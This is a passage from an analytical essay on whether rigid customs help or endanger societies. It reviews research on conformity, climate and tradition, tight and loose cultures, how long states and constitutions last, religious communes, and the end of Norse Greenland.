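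About 5 per cent of participants usually did the opposite of what they saw, while 40 per cent never did. Even participants who saw only one person's choice went against it in 14 per cent of decisions, a behaviour that most models leave out. While the environment was stable, this usually made them wrong. But it meant that some people kept choosing the unpopular colour, so when the environment switched, they were already right and others could copy them. Among participants who saw three generations' choices, some of the contrariness was better timed. Two generations after a switch, their typical rate of going against the overall majority rose to 22 per cent, as people noticed that one colour was gaining support and joined it early.

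Morgan and colleagues suggest that persistent contrariness may have evolved because it helps the group, or because it helps contrarians stand out and attract followers. Earlier experimenters usually attributed it to participants who distrusted the experiment or didn't care about the answer. The population benefits equally whatever the motive. However, the design makes contrarians look more useful than they would be outside the experiment. There are only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects the correct one already holds the answer that will be correct after the next change. A farmer who rejects the local way of planting has many alternatives, most of which will never work.

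The experiment also lacks much of what makes real customs hard to change. Participants were strangers who spent about ten minutes on the task for a dollar and a bonus of up to another dollar. Nobody punished dissent, nobody's way of life depended on choosing blue, and each person could switch colours without waiting for the others. Every generation had 40 members however badly the last one had done, so no population could die out, and no stable period lasted longer than 10 generations. But participants also could not see who was successful or improve a practice bit by bit, both of which help real societies adapt. The experiment is good evidence that people conform strongly enough to make a sudden change more harmful, even when they expect changes. We can't infer from it how large that harm is for a civilisation.

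### Climate and attachment to tradition

Rogers's model predicts more copying where conditions change less from one generation to the next. The economists Giuliano and Nunn (2021) tested this in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* by examining whether people whose ancestors lived in a stable climate are more attached to tradition today.

People have sometimes followed a custom without knowing how it helped them. In many parts of Latin America, for example, cooks boil dried maize with limestone or ash before mashing it into dough. The treatment lets the body absorb more niacin and so prevents pellagra, a deficiency disease common among people who live mainly on maize.

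Giuliano and Nunn measured climate stability using temperatures reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores, corals and other natural records. They divided the years from 500 to 1900 into seventy 20-year generations, averaged the temperature in each, and calculated how much these averages varied in each part of the world. They then matched the results to the traditional homelands of about 1,300 ethnic groups. A region where the temperature varies widely from year to year but has the same average in every generation counts as stable, because parents and children there face the same conditions.

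The measure of tradition came from the World Values Survey, an international series of opinion surveys. Interviewers describe a person to whom tradition and family customs are important, and respondents say on a six-point scale how much they resemble that person. Across 75 countries, people whose ancestors had lived with a less stable climate cared less about tradition. With controls for distance from the equator, present income and early economic and political development, a one-standard-deviation increase in climate instability was associated with a score 0.2 points lower, about a third of the typical difference between countries.

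The relationship is much weaker among individuals. Giuliano and Nunn compared people from different ethnic groups within the same country, using about 112,000 respondents from 178 groups. A one-standard-deviation increase in ancestral climate instability lowered the score by only a twentieth of the typical difference between people. An unstable ancestral climate may therefore shift a country's average a little, but it barely predicts how traditional a particular person is.

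Giuliano and Nunn also looked at behaviour, because people who say tradition matters may not keep it. They found that polygamy, marriage between cousins and women's participation in paid work had persisted less in countries with a less stable ancestral climate. In the country with the most stable climate, each extra 10 percentage points in the share of women in the labour force in 1970 was associated with 6 to 7 more in 2012. In the country with the least stable climate, the 1970 figure did not predict the 2012 figure.

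Giuliano and Nunn then turned to people who had left their ancestral surroundings or faced pressure to give up their customs. Children of immigrants to the United States were less likely to marry within their ancestral group, or to speak its language at home, if the family came from a country with a less stable climate. Indigenous people in the United States and Canada were less likely to speak their traditional language if the climate of their ancestral lands had been less stable. Annual drought records for North America let Giuliano and Nunn separate changes between generations from changes between years, and the changes between generations still mattered after they allowed for the yearly ones.

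Climate stability could be a proxy for some other cause. Temperatures vary more between generations far from the equator, and richer countries tend to have had less stable climates, so Giuliano and Nunn controlled for both latitude and wealth. They also repeated the country comparison without the Americas, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, where large migrations might have distorted it, and got nearly the same result. Ancestral climate instability did not predict other standard measures of culture, so it isn't a general marker of modern or Western culture. But neighbouring countries share religions and histories as well as climates, so the 75 countries provide far fewer than 75 independent tests.

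### A disputed replication

In *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, a replication published in Economic Inquiry, the economists Bertoli, Clerc and two colleagues (2026) checked the computer code behind Giuliano and Nunn's results against their published descriptions. The replication covered only the analyses of individuals, not the comparison of attitudes across 75 countries or the persistence of customs such as polygamy. Its 2024 manuscript lists 26 coding mistakes, 14 of which the economists could correct with the data that Giuliano and Nunn had released.

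Several of the mistakes affected many people at once. The 1930 census had no question about the language people spoke at home. A public database had filled the gap with answers about mother tongue, which census takers were supposed to collect only from people born abroad. As a result, 68 of 83 Native American groups appeared to have no speakers of their own language that year. Later censuses did not record the language of children under five, and the code counted all of them as non-speakers.

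The analyses were also meant to compare people living in the same place, but the code treated everyone outside an identified metropolitan area as living in one location. In the study of Native Americans, this group made up 60 to 75 per cent of the sample. When measuring how different people's ancestral languages were from English, the code mistakenly treated French Canadians' ancestral language as English.

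Bertoli and colleagues made all the corrections they could and report that 9 of the 17 main estimates were then no longer distinguishable from zero. One of the nine is borderline; they call it insignificant in the text but mark it as significant in the table. The results changed most for the language that descendants of immigrants speak at home. Across all these descendants, the relationship with ancestral climate disappeared. But in a more direct test, among people living with their parents, having a parent who spoke a foreign language still made less difference to the child's own language if the family's ancestral climate had been unstable. The findings about marriage weakened only slightly.

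For Native Americans, the result depended on whether the replicators included people outside metropolitan areas. When they did, the relationship with climate remained strong, although the corrected data covered only 19 ethnic groups. When they left these people out, the estimate shrank by about 70 per cent and could have been due to chance.

In *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, a reply to an earlier draft, Giuliano and Nunn (2024) maintain that their original results are correct and that their code did what they intended. They object most strongly to leaving out rural America, since many Indigenous people live there and city dwellers may be less attached to tradition. They also see no reason to exclude groups such as Puerto Ricans and Pakistanis because English is an official language where their families came from, since most of these people in the sample speak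 another language at home. They concede that some of their descriptions were imprecise and that their analysis of marriage included about 1,000 unmarried couples. A published correction had already changed some of the wording.

Bertoli and colleagues say they are judging only whether the code matches the text, not which analysis makes better economic sense. Giuliano and Nunn are right that a study of Native Americans should include rural ones, but putting rural Maine and rural Arizona in the same category defeats the purpose of comparing neighbours. It is better to treat the rural part of each state as a separate place, as they do in their reply. With that change, Native Americans with less stable ancestral climates were still less likely to speak their traditional language. Among those living with their parents, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but the parents' language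 still had less influence on their children's when ancestral climates were less stable.

The most dependable of these results is that parents seem to pass on their language less reliably where the ancestral climate was less stable. The broader claim, that such people keep fewer traditions overall, depends more on whom the researchers include. Neither result shows that traditional societies are in danger. Speaking Polish at home in Chicago does no harm, and in the maize example tradition protected people's health. If Giuliano and Nunn are right, people's attachment to tradition partly reflects how useful it was to their ancestors, which could leave those whose ancestors lived in stable conditions badly prepared for unstable ones. To test that, researchers would have to compare how such peoples fared after a sudden change.

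### Tight and loose cultures

The rival hypothesis predicts that societies which easily drop their norms will do badly under temporary threats. The psychologist Michele Gelfand has studied a related difference between cultures. She calls a society tight if it has strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and loose if it has weak norms and more tolerance. In 2011 she and her colleagues published a comparison of 33 nations. According to Discover Magazine's *Loose vs. tight societies*, the tight nations included Singapore, Japan and Pakistan, and the loose ones included New Zealand, the Netherlands and the United States.

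Gelfand argues that danger makes coordination more valuable. People who face invasion, famine or disease need to rely on one another to follow the rules, so they can tolerate less deviance than people who live in safety. In a later review, Gelfand (2021) reports that nations that had faced more natural and human-made threats had stronger norms and punished deviance more. This suggests that strict norms are an adaptation to danger, and that a society that relaxes them in safe times could be less able to cope when danger returns.

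*The relationship between cultural tightness–looseness and COVID-19 cases and deaths*, by Gelfand, Jackson and colleagues, compared countries during the first ten months of the pandemic, using tightness scores from earlier research. According to NPR's report on the study, loose nations had 7,132 cases and 183 deaths per million people, while tight nations had 1,428 cases and 21 deaths per million. The comparison covered 57 countries and took a number of other factors into account, according to the University of Maryland's *'Tight' cultures had fewer cases, deaths from COVID-19, new Gelfand research shows*.

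According to ScienceAlert, Gelfand and her colleagues also examined a survey of 22 countries and found that people in looser cultures worried far less about catching the virus, although they were more likely to catch it. Gelfand found this surprising, since fear usually rises during a shared threat and leads people to tighten their norms. If loose societies are slow to become afraid, they may also be slow to tighten their norms, even when they are free to do so.

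A comparison of 57 countries can't separate the effect of tightness from the effects of other differences between them. Official death counts are a particular problem. WGCU News (2021) reported 152 deaths per 100,000 people in the United States and 0.03 in Burundi, a gap that must partly reflect how many deaths each country could detect. Some tight societies in East Asia had also fought the 2003 SARS outbreak and had plans ready. The researchers regard tightness as one important factor among several. The study ended before most people could be vaccinated, so it covers the stage of the pandemic when obeying rules about distance and masks mattered most.

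### Two things called tightness

A more basic objection is that the word "tight" covers two things that need not go together. *Strict norms and perceived cultural tightness have distinct societal consequences* (2026) separates them using answers from 25,000 people in 83 societies. Perceived tightness is how far people believe their society has clear norms that others obey. Norm strictness is how much the norms actually restrict everyday behaviour, measured with 150 survey items. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10 (where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship).

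Singapore had the highest perceived tightness of the 83 societies, but its norms were among the less strict. Sweden had a similar combination. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, people reported strict norms but little sense that society was orderly. Japan and Rwanda scored high on both measures.

Lower COVID-19 mortality was associated only with higher perceived tightness. Countries with stricter norms had higher mortality, which the researchers interpret as a sign that rigid behaviour makes it harder to adapt to a new crisis. They also re-examined Gelfand's 2011 data on 32 societies and again found almost no relationship between perceived tightness and the strictness of norms. In those data, countries with high child mortality and many infectious diseases had stricter norms, but not higher perceived tightness.

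This fits poorly with the idea that danger produces the norms that later protect people from it. Past danger was associated with strict norms, but the societies that did well in the pandemic were those whose members believed that people generally follow the rules. Such a belief can help even when there are few rules. If I expect my neighbours to stay at home when they are ill, my own effort to do so is worthwhile, whatever our customs about dress or marriage.

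However, the higher mortality in strict societies is weaker evidence than it looks. Strict norms are much more common where child mortality is high, and such countries tend to be poor and have weak health systems. A poor country with strict customs may have lost more people to COVID-19 because it lacked oxygen and hospital beds, not because its people refused to change. The supplement to *Strict norms and perceived cultural tightness have distinct societal consequences* lists age, obesity, high blood pressure and inequality as the other predictors of COVID-19 mortality, but not national wealth or the quality of medical care. Some national samples were also small, with 49 people in Chad and 55 in Algeria.

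Neither kind of tightness is the same as rigidity. The rules that mattered during the pandemic were new, and obeying them meant giving up old customs such as shaking hands, visiting relatives and attending funerals. A tight society can change quickly if its members obey whoever announces the change. The COVID-19 comparison therefore gives little support to keeping old norms when conditions change. It is better evidence that a society benefits from being able to act together, which could help it defend a custom or abandon one.

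That ability may also be limited to certain kinds of threat. *Cultural tightness does not predict action on the collective threat* (2021), a published response to Gelfand's study, reports that tighter countries have not done more about climate change. A preprint, *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, likewise finds that people in tighter nations are no more responsive to attempts to change behaviour by appealing to social norms. In an epidemic, the danger is visible within weeks and governments can order people to stay at home. With a slow threat such as climate change, a society first has to agree that its present habits are the problem, and a strong tendency to follow existing norms may not help it do that.

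## How long states, constitutions and communities last

Unlike experiments and surveys, historical records show how long societies last. Historians have dated the beginnings and ends of hundreds of states, constitutions and communes. Researchers have studied these dates using survival analysis, the statistical method also used to study deaths in people and breakdowns in machines. If societies grow more rigid with age, and rigidity is dangerous, old societies should be more likely to end than young ones. If demanding rules hold a community together, strict communities should outlast lenient ones.

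### The hazard rate

Survival analysis starts from the hazard rate, which is the chance that something ends in the next period, given that it has lasted until now. For 90-year-olds, the yearly hazard rate is the share who die before they turn 91. *Demographics of co-ageing complex systems* (Eskin and Vural, 2024) defines ageing by the slope of this rate over time, so a state ages if its risk of ending rises as it gets older.

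According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), a person's risk of dying roughly doubles every six or seven years, so few people live past 100. Harper's *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* gives house sparrows as an example of a species that doesn't age, meaning that its members die at the same rate whatever their age.

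The table shows what share of a group of states would survive under three invented hazard rates. At a constant rate of *h* per year, the share surviving after *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

| Age in years | Constant at 0.5% a year | Starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every 50 years | Rises from 0 to 0.7% a year over 200 years, then stays level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 81% | 84% |
| 200 | 37% | 34% | 50% |
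| 300 | 22% | 1% | 25% |
| 400 | 13% | almost none | 12% |

An average lifespan is not enough to tell which of these patterns applies. If the risk of ending is a constant 0.5 per cent a year, the average state lasts 200 years, but one that has already lasted 600 years can expect another 200. Risk might even fall with age. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting societal collapse, describes a proposal by the writer Nassim Taleb that the longer human projects, including civilisations, have lasted, the longer they are likely to continue.

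### The first two centuries of a state

The best-known early analysis is Samuel Arbesman's study of 42 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600. He found that these empires were as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200, according to Kemp (2024) in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*. Anders Sandberg later got the same result from other lists of civilisations, according to Sivadas in *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats*.

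Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used a much larger sample and came to a different conclusion. They analysed 324 states dating from 2000 BC to AD 1800, drawn from MOROS, a database that team member Luke Kemp had compiled. They then repeated the analysis with 291 polities from Seshat, a databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. In both sets, the risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off.

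The evidence for this pattern is that there were fewer early deaths than a constant hazard rate predicts. At a constant rate, very short lifespans would be the most common, because the group is largest at the start and loses the same fraction every year. In both databases, the most common lifespan was around 200 years.

Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) takes its misleading headline from this result. A state's risk of ending doesn't jump at its 200th year, and is about the same in its fourth century as in its third. The article quotes the researchers' conclusion that new states seem to have "some benefit of youth" that fades.

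Conquest, coups, earthquakes and droughts are the visible causes when most states end. Scheffer and colleagues suggest four mechanisms that could, over a couple of centuries, make a state less able to recover from such shocks: environmental degradation, increasing complexity, growing inequality, and extractive institutions, which transfer wealth from most of the population to a small elite. They did not test any of these mechanisms against the lifespan data.

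There is some separate evidence that societies can lose resilience. Kemp's BBC article *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) describes research on the first farmers of Neolithic Europe, who went through repeated crises of warfare and falling population. Just before a collapse, their population took longer to recover from shocks such as drought. This slower recovery is more direct evidence of lost resilience than a list of dates, although it comes from populations of farmers rather than states.

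### States that left no trace

In *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (2024), the physicist Tobias Wand offers a simpler explanation for why so few states appear to have collapsed early. A state that collapsed after 15 years may have left too little for archaeologists to find, or historians may have classified it as an uprising. Wand mentions the republican Commonwealth of England, which lasted 11 years. The Seshat researchers also sampled mostly at intervals of 100 years, so they could easily miss a state that rose and fell between two sampling dates.

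Wand assumed that the hazard rate never changes, but that a state's chance of entering the database grows with its lifespan, from almost zero for the briefest states to almost certainty for the longest. Multiplying the two gives the lifespans that historians should expect to see:

share of recorded states that lasted *t* years ∝ e^(−*at*) × (1 − e^(−*bt*)),

where *a* is the hazard rate and *b* sets how quickly the chance of being recorded grows with a state's lifespan. Suppose that every state has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending each year, and that *b* is 0.01, so that a state lasting 10 years has about a 10 per cent chance of entering the records and one lasting 200 years has an 86 per cent chance. The table shows the hazard rate that a historian would calculate from the recorded states.

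| Age of state in years | True yearly risk | Apparent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.36% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 0.48% |

In the example, the apparent risk rises for two centuries and then levels off, as Scheffer and colleagues found, even though no state's actual risk increases with age.

When Wand fitted this model to the real data, it described the MOROS lifespans essentially as well as the ageing model did. The two differed by only about 1.1 on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, which is negligible. The ageing model did slightly better on the Seshat data. Wand does not claim to have refuted the original finding, and Scheffer and colleagues had warned that their selection was biased against poorly documented areas. Researchers can't tell from lifespans alone which explanation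 is right. They would need to find out how many short-lived states are missing, perhaps by looking only at regions where chroniclers recorded even brief reigns.

The agreement between the two databases is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Kemp used Seshat as one of the four main sources for MOROS, so the databases share some states and may share errors in their dates.

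Other re-analyses reach different results depending on the sample and the method. Harper analysed an earlier list by Kemp of 87 civilisations that lasted between 14 and 1,150 years, and found a constant risk of ending of about 0.35 per cent a year. At that rate, half of them would end within about 200 years (Harper gives a half-life of 82 years, which doesn't follow from the rate). But in another paper, *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, Harper concludes that the risk rose with age for civilisations from the same four millennia.

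The dates are partly conventions too. Kemp calls them rough agreement among experts, who often do not define the end of a state. The end of the Byzantine Empire could be dated to 1453, when the Ottomans took Constantinople, to 1204, when crusaders sacked the city and divided up the empire's lands, or to the seventh century, when the empire lost much of its territory to the Islamic Caliphate. Scheffer and colleagues used both the earliest and latest credible dates to allow for this. They also repeated the analysis without dynasties, which often end through a failed succession, and the risk of ending still rose with age.

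### From age to rigidity

If states do age, rigidity may not be the cause. Scheffer and colleagues measured how old states were, not how readily they changed their laws or customs. Two of the four mechanisms they suggest, soil exhaustion and inequality, can ruin even a state that reforms constantly. Extractive institutions are the mechanism closest to rigidity, since the elite that benefits from them will usually resist reform. Mancur Olson's theory that interest groups accumulate as long as a society remains stable would also predict that a state's risk of ending rises with age. Robin Hanson cites data of this kind to argue that institutions decay.

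MOROS also has no category for a state that survived by transforming itself. Rome's change from a republic to an empire can count as an ending, and so can a coup that installed a new Chinese dynasty. Kemp hopes to separate such cases from real collapses in a later version. Until then, the data may record a state that reformed radically as dead and a neighbour that changed nothing as a survivor. The database also can't confirm a claim by Tim Lenton, another member of the team, who said in a University of Exeter press release that some past societies had survived their crises and lasted far longer, though they "had to reinvent themselves" to do it.

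The levelling-off is also hard to interpret because the most fragile states tend to drop out first. If half of all new states had a constant yearly risk of 1 per cent and the other half 0.25 per cent, the average risk would start at 0.63 per cent and fall to 0.39 per cent among the survivors after 200 years. The rate for the whole group could therefore stay level even while each state became more fragile. The curve would look much the same whether rigidity made states fragile, in which case the oldest survivors would tend to be flexible, or protected them, in which case they would tend to be rigid.

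A model without cultural rigidity can also produce state lifespans of about 200 years. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates Old World history, with agrarian states collapsing when their elites outgrow the positions available to them. The earliest states take around 500 years to reach that point, while their successors start with larger populations and take only about 200. Such collapses end 30 per cent of the simulated states, including all the largest empires, and growing neighbours annex the rest. A state annexed by a stronger neighbour may still have had adaptable customs.

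Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, propose a mechanism closer to rigidity. They suggest that the work of administering and coordinating an empire grows exponentially until it outweighs the gains from expansion. They call this burden the chronophage, or time-eater. Their equation for an empire's territory, *x*, is

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − e^(*αt*)),

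where *r* is the rate at which the empire expands when it is young, *α* is the rate at which the burden grows, and *t* is the number of years since the peak (negative before it). Long before the peak, the exponential term is close to zero and the empire grows at nearly the rate *r*. At the peak, the term equals one and growth stops. From then on the empire shrinks, faster and faster in proportion to its size.

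The equation fitted the territory of 14 empires, from the Mongols to Napoleonic France. For the British Empire, the fitted burden grows by about 7 per cent a year. Roman and colleagues compare this with the growth of the Colonial Service from about 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or 5 to 7 per cent a year.

The fit is weak evidence for the mechanism. The burden in the equation depends only on time, so every empire has to decline however well it reforms, and the 14 cases include no empire that avoided decline. More than half the growth in the Colonial Service came after 1938, when the empire had already stopped expanding, so extra officers can hardly have caused the turning point. Roman and colleagues measure the burden differently for each empire they check. For Nazi Germany they use the square root of national output, which would normally count as a strength. They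 also removed some sudden losses from the data as probable quirks of reporting, including a fall in Mongol territory from 24 million to 11 million square kilometres in one year. This makes decline look more gradual and removes the kind of abrupt loss that brittle empires would be expected to suffer.

Archaeological evidence suggests that inequality and repeated downturns don't always weaken communities. *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record* reports that settlements in more complex societies tended to last longer where houses were more unequal. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* found that populations that had gone through more frequent downturns coped better with later ones. The researchers speculate that downturns taught survivors about their land and strengthened the networks through which they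 shared knowledge. This fits Whitehead and Richerson's model, in which small shocks keep individual learning worthwhile. On that view, long periods of calm would make a state vulnerable, and its age would matter only because old states have often had such periods.

Firms accumulate rules and routines too, but older firms aren't clearly more likely to disappear. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009 and found that a company's chance of disappearing hardly depended on its age. A typical company lasted about 10 years, according to Fortune's *This is how long your business will last according to science* (2015). Little quantitative work existed before the study, as Hamilton pointed out, and earlier results conflicted. Company lifespans are only loosely comparable to those of states,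 because listed companies often disappear when another firm buys them, which may be a sign of success.

### National constitutions

Constitutions provide a better test of how rigidity affects survival than states do, because most set out rules for amending them. Researchers can compare constitutions that are easy to change with those that are hard to change. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that the dead would not rule the living. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, reports that only half of national constitutions last longer than that.

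The book grew out of a working paper. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), the same three scholars introduced a dataset that recorded when countries had adopted and replaced their constitutions and what the documents contained. Wars and other crises made replacement more likely, and the ambition of presidents and other executives was a principal threat. But constitutions differed in how well they withstood these pressures, and three features of their design went with longer life:

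- Flexibility is how easily people can amend or reinterpret the constitution.
- Inclusion is how widely political and social groups take part in making the constitution and have a stake in keeping it.
- Specificity is how much detail the constitution contains and how many subjects it covers.

The explanation treats a constitution as a bargain. When circumstances change, a group that now does badly under the bargain can put up with it, try to amend it, or try to replace it. Suppose a region's politicians judge that it loses 20 units a year under an outdated system of representation, and that an amendment would take 10 units of political effort and a new constitution 30. The region will seek the amendment, and the constitution will survive. If an amendment would instead take 50 units, the region will put up with the old system for a while. But if its annual losses grow to 35, they will exceed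 the 30 units needed for a new constitution, and the region will seek to replace the old one. The difficult amendment procedure will then have delayed change and made it larger.

Inclusion helps a constitution last because groups that helped negotiate it have a reason to defend it. Specificity helps because groups that spent months negotiating the details are reluctant to start again, and because detailed provisions make it easier to see when a president has broken them. A long, detailed constitution may therefore outlast a short one, provided that people can revise the details.

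The link between flexible rules and long-lived constitutions is the most direct statistical support for the view that rigid institutions break. This evidence has at least three weaknesses, and causation may run the other way. Where rival parties trust each other, they can accept an easy amendment procedure because neither expects the other to abuse it. Where they don't, each will insist on safeguards. Trust would then produce both flexible rules and long-lived constitutions, even if the rules had no effect. Age can also produce flexibility, since judges and politicians who have worked under a constitution for a century have had time to find ways around its awkward parts.

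Ginsburg and Melton later compared 790 past and present constitutions and found that the formal amendment procedure did not reliably predict how often people amended them. They suggested that countries have amendment cultures, meaning shared expectations about whether amendment is a normal thing to do. People may often change a law that is hard to repeal, or leave an easy procedure unused for generations because they have come to revere the text.

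The other weakness is how scholars count. They treat a constitution as having survived if a country rewrites half of it through the existing procedure, but as having ended if the country makes the same changes through a new constitutional convention. Some lists date Denmark's constitution from 1849 and others from 1953, when the Danes adopted a heavily revised text. Flexible constitutions are therefore bound to last longer to some extent, because they can absorb changes that would count as the end of a less flexible one.

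The United States Constitution is an exception. It is short and hard to amend, and a narrow group of men wrote it, so the three scholars' model predicts a short life for it. They compare it to Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite smoking for most of her life. A statistical tendency can hold despite one such exception, but averages are an unreliable guide to the fate of a single society. The Constitution may also be less rigid than it looks, since courts have repeatedly given old clauses new meanings.

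The end of a constitution need not be a failure for the people who live under it. France has replaced its constitution many times, and the 1958 replacement ended a system that its own leaders could not reform. The 2006 draft of the working paper begins with an old joke in which a man asks a librarian for the French constitution and learns that the library doesn't stock periodicals. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) discusses whether endurance is desirable at all.

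A constitution can also survive while losing one of its protections. A president who wants to stay in office beyond a two-term limit can overthrow the constitution, or can have the limit removed if the text is easy to amend. The dataset records only the overthrow as the end of a constitution, although both countries have lost the same protection.

### Communes and strict churches

The strongest statistical evidence for the rival hypothesis, that societies need rules which members keep even when it is inconvenient, comes from much smaller communities, the many communes of nineteenth-century America. Their members lived and worked together and often owned everything in common. Each commune had to solve the problem that a lazy member could eat as well from the common store as a hard-working one.

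In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected historical records on the constraints and rituals that 83 communes imposed on their members. Members might have to give up alcohol, meat, private property or contact with outsiders. Religious communes with more of these requirements tended to last longer. In secular communes, extra requirements made no clear difference.

Sosis and Bressler tested the theory that demanding rituals and taboos let members of a community show that they mean to stay and contribute. Under this theory, someone who plans to live off other people's work will not want to sit through hours of prayer and give up meat, so members can trust those who do.

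The economist Laurence Iannaccone had already worked out why apparently pointless prohibitions might benefit a group. *Sacrifice and stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) treats religion as a club whose members benefit from one another's participation. Singing, for example, is better in a full and enthusiastic congregation than in a half-empty one. Suppose that ten members give seven hours a week to their church and another ten give one hour. The average is four, and the casual members enjoy a livelier church than their own efforts would produce. If the church then requires a strange style of dress, which is useful only because it makes outside jobs and friendships difficult, the casual members will probably leave. The average rises to seven, and those who remain are better off if they value the more committed church above the jobs and friendships they may lose.

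The model needs no special assumptions about religion, and Iannaccone also applies it to fraternities, political parties and families. The evidence is less favourable for secular groups. *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018) compared 11 of them, including four American fraternities that demand a great deal of their members, and found that costs did not explain trust. This matches the finding that costly rules did not help secular communes last longer. Costs alone apparently don't hold a group together, so religion must add something.

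Religion might help communes last by making their rules unchangeable. Members of a secular commune who have to give up coffee can ask what the rule achieves, and vote it out if they dislike the answer. Members of a religious commune may believe that the rule comes from God and that nobody has the authority to repeal it. But the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge pointed out another difference. Religious communes promise their main reward in the next life, so a disappointing harvest doesn't refute the promise, whereas secular communes promise a better life on earth, and members can see whether it has arrived. On this explanation, a religious commune could revise its rules every decade and still keep its members' loyalty.

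Sosis and Bressler's comparison does not distinguish between these possibilities, because they measured how demanding the rules were, not how often communes changed them. A strict commune could still be flexible if its leaders replaced one sacrifice with another as circumstances changed. Iannaccone's model implies that a church should make such adjustments. A requirement that is too light will not deter casual members, while one that is too heavy will drive out committed ones, and the right level depends on what life outside offers. If society becomes richer or more tolerant, a rule that used to work may become too demanding or no longer be a sacrifice. To show that unchangeability helps, researchers would have to compare equally strict communes that differed in how readily they revised their rules.

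Demanding communes may last longer partly because the people who join them are probably more committed to begin with, and a commune that lasts also has more time to accumulate rules. Survival is also a debatable measure of success. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter also found that the communes asking most of their members did best, but she counted a commune as successful if it survived for 25 years. Later scholars objected that this leaves out why people joined and whether the commune achieved what its members wanted.

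Communes faced different dangers from states. The United States protected them, and unhappy members were free to go, so the main threat was that people would stop cooperating or leave. Strict rules work well against that threat, but they may do nothing against a change in outside conditions. The Shakers, a Christian sect, were both helped and harmed by their rule of celibacy. Members proved their commitment by staying celibate, and Shaker villages lasted far longer than most communes. But the Shakers had no children of their own, so they relied on converts and adopted orphans. When both became scarce, the villages closed one after another.

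## Collapses blamed on custom: Norse Greenland and the American Southwest

Lists of dates don't show whether customs caused a society to end, so writers who think that rigidity destroys societies rely heavily on individual cases. One of the best known is Norse Greenland. Settlers from Iceland founded it around 985, and their descendants lived among the fjords of the south-west coast for more than 450 years. Most lived in the Eastern Settlement, near the island's southern tip, and the rest in the smaller Western Settlement, near present-day Nuuk. The Western Settlement ended in the fourteenth century and the Eastern Settlement by about 1450. *The Vikings who vanished* (Shea, 2026) describes how the missionary Hans Egede sailed from Norway in 1721 to convert the Norse to Lutheranism but found only Inuit, who had moved into the area from the north.

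### Diamond's account

The geographer Jared Diamond gave Norse Greenland a central place in his bestseller *Collapse* (2005). He named five causes of its end: Norse damage to soil and woodland, a cooling climate, declining trade with Norway, hostility from the Inuit, and the settlers' conservatism.

In Diamond's account, conservatism kept the Norse from dealing with the other four factors. They thought of themselves as Christian Europeans, so they kept cattle that needed shelter and hay all winter, followed European fashions in dress, and spent scarce labour and ivory on churches. Their Inuit neighbours had kayaks and harpoons and could catch ringed seals through the winter ice, but the Norse adopted none of these methods. Diamond concluded that they starved where other people could find food. He also thought that their conservatism and solidarity had helped them survive for centuries in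 a hard country, so his account is compatible with both hypotheses about rigidity.

Jones reported that Whitehead and Richerson gave a similar account when they linked their model to the Norse. Thomas McGovern, an archaeologist who has studied the Norse for more than 40 years, summed up the old view for Shea: "they're all maladapted, and they all died when it got cold." McGovern, who took a similar view in his own doctoral dissertation, jokes in Air & Space Magazine's *Why Did Greenland's Vikings Vanish?* that it's a good thing universities can't take a PhD back.

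### What the Greenlanders changed

Food from the sea leaves a different mix of carbon and nitrogen isotopes in human bone than food from the land, so archaeologists can estimate from a skeleton how much of each a person ate. Dugmore, McGovern and colleagues report in *Cultural adaptation, compounding vulnerabilities and conjunctures in Norse Greenland* (2012) that the marine share of the Greenlanders' diet rose from about 40 per cent to about 80 per cent. Seal bones became more common in their rubbish heaps over the same period. The early settlers also ate dairy food, and *Direct evidence of milk consumption from ancient human dental calculus* describes milk proteins on the teeth of two people from a cemetery in use before about 1250. Christian Madsen of the National Museum of Denmark told Shea that the Norse were essentially "hunters that farm a bit".

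The Norse made their first large change, to their diet, as soon as they arrived in Greenland. In Iceland they ate a great deal of cod, but fish bones are rare at Greenland sites, even where archaeologists have sieved the soil for them. Diamond suspected a taboo against fish. Dugmore and colleagues think the reason was practical. Harp and hooded seals reached the coast in spring, when winter stores were running out and the men had not yet left for the summer walrus hunt. Winter fishing, which suited Icelanders, was less practical in Greenland because of the sea ice.

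The Norse adjusted their farming too. Pigs, which damage pasture, had almost disappeared from the North Atlantic settlements by the early thirteenth century. In Greenland, farmers kept as many goats as sheep, probably for milk. They built stone drive lines to hunt caribou, and the herds survived nearly 500 years of hunting.

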